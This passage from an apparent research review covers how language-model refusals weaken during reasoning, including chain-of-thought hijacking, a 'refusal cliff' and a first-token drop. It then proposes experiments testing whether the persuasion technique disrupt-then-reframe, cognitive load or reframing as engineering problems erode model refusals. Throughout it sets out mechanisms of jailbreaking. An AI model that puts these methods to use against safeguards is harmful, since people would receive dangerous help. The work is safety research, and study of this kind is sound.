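| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Customer satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

Dual-process theory predicts this pattern, because keeping a preselected product takes no thought, whereas using information about other customers does. The average changes are small, but some models changed much more. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84% of the time without reasoning and 48% with it. Halimeh and colleagues claim only that the models' observable behaviour resembles people's, not that the processes behind it do.

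Following the satisfaction label was not clearly a mistake, since the agents had no instructions about taste or price and little else to go on. None of the choices involved a refusal. But the experiment suggests how a model could talk itself into complying, by giving more weight to a reason to comply the longer it considers that reason. Reasoning models were also the ones that gave in to social cues in the large persuasion study by Meincke and colleagues.

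### Where refusals fail during reasoning

Reasoning seems most likely to do harm when it is about something else. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, found that models complied with harmful requests much more often after long reasoning about harmless problems. To investigate the cause, they measured the refusal signal in Qwen3 14B, an open reasoning model:

*R* = ⟨*h*, *v*⟩

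Here *h* is the model's activations at the last token of the input and *v* is the refusal direction, scaled to length one, so a larger *R* means a stronger signal. The researchers kept the harmless problem the same and cut off the reasoning about it at six lengths, from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. As the reasoning lengthened, *R* fell for harmful requests but changed little for harmless ones.

The model's attention to the harmful words also fell relative to its attention to the harmless problem. When the researchers disabled some of the attention components where this decline was clearest, the refusal signal weakened more than when they disabled the same number at random. These results support the capacity view's idea that extra text can dilute the influence of a request, but they don't prove it. Disabling a component shows that it supports refusal, but doesn't show that the model complied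 because the component attended less to the harmful words.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, found a more sudden failure. They trained a simple classifier that used a model's activations at any token to estimate the probability that the model would refuse. In reasoning models that did badly on safety tests, the estimate rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request, then levelled off about as high as in well-aligned models. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, a drop the researchers call the refusal cliff. Better-aligned models, including the reasoning version of Qwen3, had little or no cliff.

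When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short, the cliff shrank and the models refused more often. They also trained two of the models further on just 700 examples, chosen because they showed the largest cliffs. The rate of harmful answers on one test fell from about 32% to between 3% and 5%, which suggests that the models already had much of what they needed to refuse.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found that the refusal signal weakens at the start of the reasoning. They compared three small DeepSeek reasoning models, each with an ordinary chat model from the same family. While processing a harmful request, the two models in each pair had partly similar refusal signals. At the first token of the output, the signal stayed strong in the ordinary model but fell in the reasoning model. The gap between the models widened by 189%, 100% and 20% of the average signal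 strength in the three pairs.

The reasoning models nearly always began with an agreeable word such as "Okay". When the researchers started the reasoning with one safety-related word instead, unsafe answers to harmful requests fell from 37% to 4% in one model and from 49% to 20% in another. Longer safety-related openings of up to eight tokens mostly did no better.

| Study | When the refusal signal falls | Subject of the reasoning | Models |
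|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, Fu and colleagues | Gradually, as the reasoning gets longer | A harmless problem | Mainly Qwen3 14B |
| Yin and colleagues | At the last tokens before the answer | The harmful request | Several poorly aligned models |
| Yang, Yu and colleagues | At the first token of the reasoning | The harmful request | Three small DeepSeek models |

The gradual decline is compatible with both sudden drops, because it occurred while the model was reasoning about something else. It also appeared in Qwen3, a model family with little or no refusal cliff, so the decline is probably a separate failure.

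The two sudden drops are harder to reconcile, because both groups studied the same DeepSeek models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Yang, Yu and colleagues saw the refusal signal collapse at the first token of the reasoning, yet Yin and colleagues, using a classifier, measured a strong signal for most of the reasoning that followed. The signal may fall as the model writes its agreeable opening, recover as the reasoning mentions the danger, and fall again as the answer begins. Yin and colleagues could have missed a dip at a single token because they rescaled texts of different lengths to a common scale. But when Yang, Yu and colleagues prevented the first drop, the signal was stronger throughout the rest of the reasoning, so any natural recovery is probably incomplete.

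The two groups may also have measured different things. Yin and colleagues trained their classifier on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so it may partly detect a harmful subject. Both measurements could be right if a reasoning model still represents a request as harmful after its tendency to refuse has faded.

Both drops also occur where the model begins a new kind of text. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an ordinary answer. A reasoning model opens both its reasoning and its answer, and safety training that depends on a stock opening phrase may protect neither well.

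The drop at the first token does not determine whether a model refuses, since the models began agreeably even when they went on to refuse. In one model, the signal also fell on harmless requests, so the drop may partly reflect how such models start to reason about anything. To prevent the drop, Yang, Yu and colleagues trained a special token to take the place of the safety-related word, but this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's error rate on a test of false refusals from 13.2% to 37.2%.

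The token also protected less against jailbreaks than against plain requests. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it reduced unsafe answers from 37.3% to 2.2% for plain harmful requests, but only from 50.8% to 23.2% for one set of jailbreaks. The researchers suggest that jailbreaks often keep a model from detecting harm at all, and that a stronger refusal signal at the start of the reasoning can't fully make up for this.

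### The amount of reasoning or its subject

Whether the reasoning considers the decision to help may explain much of the conflicting evidence. Models gave fewer harmful answers when their reasoning included checking a policy or looking for a hidden purpose. Their refusal signal weakened when they reasoned at length about something unrelated, and a general cue to think made little difference. The one-word openings are especially informative because they could change the subject of the reasoning while barely lengthening it. They may not have worked only by changing the subject, though, since adding the refusal direction to the model's activations at the same token was about as effective.

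Reasoning about a harmful request is not enough to make a model refuse it, because the model can think at length about how to do what the user wants. In a preliminary test by Zhao, Fu and colleagues, the model s1-32B answered 27% of 100 harmful requests when they cut its reasoning down to a placeholder, 51% when it reasoned normally with no harmless problem to distract it, and 80% when they encouraged it to reason for longer.

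A model that notices the danger must also act on it. In the long-context study by Fu and colleagues, GPT-oss-20b sometimes noticed the danger but failed to act on it. The refusal cliff may be the same failure, seen in the model's internal activity. The cliff was small or absent in better-aligned models, so training probably determines whether the conclusions a model reaches in its reasoning carry over to its answer.

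The amount of reasoning may still matter in its own right. Zhao, Fu and colleagues found that refusals weakened as harmless reasoning got longer, but GPT-OSS-120B resisted a jailbreak best at its highest level of reasoning. None of these studies compared reasoning about whether to help with equally long reasoning about something else in the same model. Length itself could therefore weaken refusals, even if useful reasoning more than makes up for it.

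More reasoning strengthened the refusals of models trained to consult a policy, as the check hypothesis predicts, but it also removed many refusals of borderline requests, as the habit hypothesis predicts. Neither hypothesis explains all of these results. In both cases, a model's first response could be a habit that reasoning can change from refusal to compliance or the reverse, depending on the reasons it produces.

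Dual-process theories suggest something similar in people. Extra time seemed to help Albarracin and Wyer's distracted students judge a newsletter's arguments, but they spent that time on the newsletter itself. Nothing in these theories suggests that spending the same time on an unrelated task would have helped.

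## Experiments that would separate the explanations

Searches in December 2026 found no experiment testing disrupt-then-reframe on a language model. Meincke and colleagues did not include it among the seven principles in their pilot (listed in Fortune, 2025), and Jordan studied a different sequence. But the experiment is feasible, and with suitable controls it could also separate the three explanations of why models' refusals fail.

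### Harmless requests that models sometimes refuse

The three views concern what weakens a refusal, so researchers can test them on harmless requests that a model sometimes refuses. If a condition raises compliance, the additional answers are safe. Requests that a model always refuses or always answers are less useful because a moderate effect might not show.

Few requests are suitable for these experiments, which need prompts that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. Jordan gave six models 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets, then repeated the refused prompts four more times, except those in the clearly harmful group. The number of prompts that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered ranged from 9 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 144 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Older test sets now draw too few refusals. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, no model refused more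 than 2.8%. The models refused 15% to 45% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer set.

Researchers can also write their own test requests. Jordan generated 400 pairs of opinion requests, and Claude Opus 5 refused the smaller request at least once in four tries in 116 of the pairs. But models decline such requests mostly for lack of evidence, so a study of safety refusals also needs harmless requests that sound dangerous, and it should report the results for each kind separately.

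The requests should also cover a wide range of topics. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) reports that within labour ethics alone, models' compliance ranged from 0% for requests about exploiting migrants to 84.4% for requests about monitoring workers. Results from a few requests on one subject might therefore not apply to others.

To measure answer quality, researchers need questions with known answers. They could train open models to refuse a harmless subject, as Nikolić and colleagues did with biology, and then see how accurate the answers are when those refusals fail. They could also ask similar questions on permitted subjects to detect false refusals.

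### Disruption, reframing and order

Each request would appear in five versions: worded plainly, with a disruption, with a reframing, with a disruption followed by a reframing, and with a reframing followed by a disruption. Comparing the first four would show whether the two parts of the technique do more together than separately. Comparing the last two would show whether their order matters, since the words are the same. None of the four studies by Davis and Knowles had all five conditions, but Kubala's telephone experiment did.

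The disruption should be brief and soon explained, like a price given in pennies and then restated in dollars. Its position matters because an odd unit for a side detail leaves the request's alarming words visible, while an odd name for the subject may hide them. On the recognition view, only the odd name should weaken refusals.

Feeley and colleagues note that the disruption-only condition may also reframe the request, because the requester asks for 300 pennies and then says that this is three dollars. When they tested that wording, 25% of 28 people or groups gave money, the same rate as for an ordinary request. An experiment on models could separate disruption from reframing by using odd wording in every prompt and adding a plain restatement of the whole request to only some of them. If the restatement brings refusals back, the odd wording had probably hidden a cue for refusal.

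The reframing has to give a simple reason to agree without describing the request in new terms, because a new description strongly affects compliance even without any disruption. In *Unpredictable Safety*, all five models complied more when harmful actions were presented as engineering or optimisation problems. A reframing that redescribed the request in this way would raise compliance so much that any effect of the disruption might be undetectable.

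Researchers should write perhaps ten versions each of the disruption and the reason, pair them with requests at random, and give each version a control of the same length and topic. An experiment with only one disruption and one reason would measure the effect of those particular phrases, and a single sentence can have a large effect. *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (2026) tested models that received tasks from another AI agent, along with a sentence saying that the task had been approved. Replacing that sentence with a sceptical one lowered a GPT model's compliance from 60.0% to 13.3% and a DeepSeek model's from 60.0% to 23.3%.

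Order could matter less to a model than to a person, because the model receives the complete message before it answers, without the salesperson's two-second pause. It could still have an effect, because most language models process each word using the words before it but not those after it, so they process a reason that follows a disruption differently from one that precedes it.

### Load, length and reasoning

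To vary load separately, researchers would present every version of a request alone, with filler, and with a second task as long as the filler. The filler should be ordinary prose, because gibberish would make the prompt odder as well as longer. The filler condition would show the effect of length, and any further drop in refusals with the second task could be due to the work of doing that task.

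A puzzle differs from a page of prose in how it looks, as well as in the work it requires. Dai and Fan used a stricter control, a puzzle with its answer printed in the prompt, which kept the material similar but left nothing to solve. If a task lowers refusals more than filler does, running this control would show whether the work of solving it was responsible.

Dai and Fan also set the difficulty of some of their tasks at 60% of what each model could manage when doing the task alone. Without this adjustment, the same puzzle might overwhelm a small model and barely occupy a large one. Researchers should also score the second task. When Claude Sonnet 5 had to count items and apply a rule to a grid, it kept 89% of its usual counting limit but got the grid right only 65% of the time. A model could similarly keep refusing because it had neglected the puzzle, and its refusals would then be weak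 evidence about whether load affects refusals.

In open models, researchers can also estimate load from internal activity. Gupta and colleagues trained a small classifier to do this using 30 measurements taken as a model processes a prompt. Across four kinds of load, its average score for telling high load from low was 0.907, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Prompt length alone scored 0.565. The classifier learned from prompts labelled as high or low load, so it may partly detect what a demanding prompt looks like. The puzzle with a printed answer would test this, because it looks demanding but should score low if the classifier tracks load.

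Researchers should check whether the model understood what the user wanted by giving it the same prompt in a separate conversation and asking it to identify the request instead of carrying it out. Asking beforehand in the same conversation might lead the model to restate the request plainly, which would change its answer. Researchers should report how often the model misunderstands but keep those trials in the main analysis. Confusing conditions will cause more misunderstandings, so dropping those trials would leave easier requests in some conditions than in others.

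Finally, researchers would run each prompt with written reasoning on and off. They would need to confirm that the setting works, as Dai and Fan did for 77 models tested both ways. In their tests, reasoning did not raise the typical model's counting limit, although it used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Reasoning seems to help more with tasks where a model can write down its progress. If the capacity view is right, reasoning should therefore do more to restore refusals when the second task is one of these.

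### Why clarification needs its own score

Scorers should record whether the model complied, partially complied, refused or asked for clarification. Many studies use only two categories, and a clarifying question fits neither. Suppose a disruption leads a model to ask what the user means in 20 of 100 conversations where it would otherwise have refused. The refusal rate would fall by 20 points, which would look like a successful jailbreak even though the model gave no help. If the 20 questions replaced compliant answers instead, the compliance rate would fall, and the model would look more cautious about the content of requests when it was only unsure what they meant.

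Kardes and colleagues propose that a disruption creates ambiguity and that the reframing works by resolving it. If something similar happens in models, they should ask for clarification more often after a disruption alone, and less often when a reframing follows. Asking for clarification would also fit the learned-pattern view, whereas a model that failed to notice anything objectionable would be more likely to answer.

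People who ask a question are more likely to agree, so an experiment on models could give the same neutral reply to every question the model asks and score its next answer separately. Jordan's scoring rules usefully count a response as clarification only if the model is waiting for a reply, so a response that answers the request and ends with a question counts as compliance.

### How large the experiment must be

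The claim that disruption and reframing work in combination is a claim about an interaction, meaning the amount by which their joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. If *p* is the compliance rate in each condition, the interaction is:

*I* = *p*(both) − *p*(disruption) − *p*(reframing) + *p*(neither)

The percentages from Davis and Knowles's second study, which Dolinski reproduces, give 70 − 35 − 30 + 25 = 30 points. The uncertainty of all four rates contributes to the standard error:

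SE = √( Σ *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

Here *n* is the number of people in each condition. The four values of *p*(1 − *p*) add up to 0.835. With the study's 20 people per condition, the standard error is about 20 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to 70 points. The full script clearly did better than either part alone, but the study does not establish that the combined effect of the parts was larger than the sum of their separate effects. Even if the true interaction was 30 points, a study of this size had only about a 31% chance of detecting it.

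The evidence on order is stronger because it compares only two rates. In the third study, the rate was 40 points higher with the usual order than with the reverse. If those groups also had 20 people each, the confidence interval is about 12 to 68 points.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction with a two-sided 5% test, an experiment needs this many independent trials per condition:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.835 / *I*²

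This gives about 73 for an interaction of 30 points, 164 for 20 points and 655 for 10 points. Experiments should be large enough to detect the smaller effects, because in later human studies the full script beat the reframing alone by about 18 points. The interaction is therefore about 18 points if disruption alone adds nothing, as Feeley and colleagues found, but only about 8 points if disruption adds the 10 points that Davis and Knowles observed.

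Experiments on models also need a human comparison group. The human interaction could be anywhere from −10 to 70, which is too wide a range to tell whether a model's interaction matches it. Estimating the human interaction properly would take about 2,620 people across the four conditions, and more for the reversed order.

Researchers also need to decide in advance whether to measure effects as differences or ratios. Suppose 10% of people comply with a plain request, 20% after a disruption, 20% after a reframing and 40% after both. The interaction is 10 percentage points when effects are measured as differences, but there is no interaction when they are measured as ratios, because each part doubles compliance whether or not the other is present. Using requests with compliance rates near the middle of the range reduces this problem, and researchers should report both measures.

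### Repeated runs and the number of requests

A model can answer the same prompt thousands of times, but 655 runs of one request per condition would give a precise result only for that request. Its subject and wording may make the model's response unusually easy or hard to influence, so the result might not hold for other requests.

Suppose the experiment uses *m* requests, each run *r* times in every condition. The standard error of the average interaction is then roughly:

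SE = √( (*σ*² + 0.835/*r*) / *m* )

The term *σ* is the standard deviation of the true interaction across requests. Adding requests shrinks the whole expression, while adding runs shrinks only the second part of the bracket.

In Jordan's results, adding requests reduced the margin of error more than adding runs of the same requests, because the effect of door-in-the-face on Claude Opus 5 varied widely between requests, with a standard deviation of 31.2 points. With 60 requests, going from one run to ten reduced the margin of error from 12.9 points to 8.6. With ten runs each, going from 10 requests to 60 reduced it from 19.4 points to 8.7. Repeats are even less informative for some models because they give almost the same answer every time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the final answers were exactly the same in 23.3% of the pairs of runs that Jordan compared.

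If the interaction between disruption and reframing varied this much, 60 requests would be too few to detect a 10-point interaction reliably, no matter how many times each was run. With ten runs per condition, the experiment would need about 140 requests to detect a 10-point interaction and 16 to detect a 30-point one. In Jordan's search of public test sets, only Haiku 4.5 had enough suitable requests to detect a 10-point interaction, so researchers testing other models would have to write more requests or accept that they could detect only larger effects.

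The full design has 30 conditions: five versions of each request, three levels of load, and reasoning on or off. With 140 requests and ten runs, that makes 42,000 conversations per model, not counting the restatements and comprehension questions. Testing three models would take 126,000 conversations, the same number that Meincke and colleagues ran for their main study.

### What each view predicts

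The capacity view corresponds to refusal as check and the recognition view to refusal as habit, so many of their predictions carry over from the human experiments. The learned-pattern view is less specific. Its strict version is that models reproduce the human result, including the need for both parts in the right order. A looser version is only that models respond to a reason to agree, as they do to other social cues. The table uses the strict version because the looser one makes no prediction about disruption.

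It also includes a condition in which the prompt mentions that everyone is busy but gives the model nothing extra to do. That helps separate this view from the capacity view, because a model that imitates hurried people should respond to the mention of hurry, while a model short of capacity should respond only to real work.

| Condition or measure | Capacity view | Recognition view | Learned-pattern view |
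|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption alone | Little change | Fewer refusals if it hides the usual cue | More clarification, little more compliance |
| Reframing alone | Little change | Little change while the cue is visible | Little change |
| Disruption, then reframing | Little change | Much the same as disruption alone | More compliance than the separate effects add up to |
| Reframing, then disruption | Little change | Same as the usual order | No better than a plain request |
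| Readable filler, plain request | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Second task, plain request | Fewer refusals than with filler | Same as with filler | Same as with filler |
| Mention of hurry, no extra task | Little change | Little change | Fewer refusals |
| Plain restatement after odd wording | Little change unless there is load | Refusals return | Little change if the reason to agree remains |
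| Reasoning on | Refusals recover under load if the reasoning considers the request | Refusals recover if the reasoning states the request plainly | The reason to agree still works |
| Answer quality where refusals fail | Worse, or other secondary instructions fail too | Normal | Normal |
| Internal refusal signal | Weakens with load when the wording is fixed | Weakens with odd wording when load is fixed | Weakens after the reason to agree, while signs of harm remain |
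| False refusals of requests normally answered | No increase without load | Increase if the added words resemble a harmful request | No increase |

The internal measurements require open models. Harmless requests that sound dangerous suit these measurements because the harm signal and the refusal signal often differ on such requests. Researchers should find the directions for both signals using requests from outside the experiment.

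### Results that would count against each view

The capacity view would be hard to defend if a second task clearly impaired the model's other work but lowered refusals no more than the same task with its answer printed. The impairment would show that the load was not too light. Supporters could still argue that load affects secondary instructions first, so the prompts should also include a comparable instruction to test this.

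If solving a puzzle caused many more refusals to fail than seeing the puzzle with its answer, even when the request was in plain words and the model identified it correctly in the comprehension test, that would be evidence against the recognition view, because the cue was present and only the work had changed. The view would also be hard to defend if odd wording weakened refusals and a plain restatement did not restore them, unless the internal signal showed that the model had still not registered the restated words.

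The interaction and the order are the decisive conditions for the strict learned-pattern view. The view would fail if both effects were close to zero in several model families, with confidence intervals narrow enough to exclude an effect of 10 points. It would also fail if compliance rose in one family and fell in another. A rise in compliance after the reframing alone would support only the looser version, so supporters should say before the experiment which version they are defending.

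More than one explanation could be partly right. For instance, odd wording might cause most failures in strong models, while a demanding task causes additional failures in weak ones. The design varies wording and load independently, so the results can be used to estimate how much each contributes and whether odd wording causes more failures under load.

### Errors in scoring

Automated judges make mistakes, and searching for stock phrases is worse. Across the prompts Jordan screened, a search for typical refusal openings put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while two judge models put it at 20.9%. The search gave a higher rate because GPT-5 mini often begins with a refusal and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, which refuses more conversationally, the search found 7.0% and the judges 11.5%.

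Jordan also chose 100 answers, mostly difficult cases, and labelled them without seeing the judges' verdicts. The two judges agreed on 89 of them, and their shared verdict matched Jordan's on 81 of those 89. In seven of the eight mismatches, the judges classed the answer as a refusal, while Jordan thought the model had complied.

Such errors have a limited effect if they are equally common in every condition. If judges missed one in ten compliant answers throughout, an interaction of 30 points would appear as 27. If judges missed one in ten only when disruption and reframing were combined, compliance there would appear to be 63% instead of 70%, and the interaction would shrink to 23 points. Judges' reliability does vary with the condition. In Jordan's tests on public requests, judges disagreed on 18.3% of answers to requests made directly and 11.1% of answers later in a conversation. People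 should therefore check a sample of answers from every condition without knowing which condition each came from.

Filters are another source of error. Of the 7,664 prompts, a provider's filter stopped 794 before Claude Opus 5 could finish an answer, while the model itself wrote 790 refusals. A second task or an odd phrase could change how often the filter blocks prompts without affecting the model's judgement, so experiments need to count blocked prompts separately from refusals.

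### Changing models and published techniques

Companies often update their models without changing the names. Eight of the nine models in Jordan's study had no fixed version, so anyone who repeats the work will be testing whatever the companies now offer. If researchers run one condition in March and another in April, an update in between could look like an effect of disruption. They can avoid this by running all the conditions in random order over the same few days. Including an open model with fixed weights would also let others repeat at least part of the experiment exactly.

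A model's training data may also include descriptions of disrupt-then-reframe. Dolinski's textbook, which is free online, prints the note-card scripts and the percentages from three of the studies. A model trained on such text might imitate the residents who complied, or it might respond more cautiously. Imitation could be mistaken for a weakness shared with humans when the model was only reproducing a published result.

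The best safeguard is to use new disruptions, with a few published ones for comparison. If only a published disruption works, such as a price in pennies, the model has probably learned the example. Researchers could also describe the new disruptions in a separate conversation and ask the model how it expects them to affect people. A model that predicts the human result correctly might be imitating it, so the most informative cases would be those where the model's prediction and behaviour differ.
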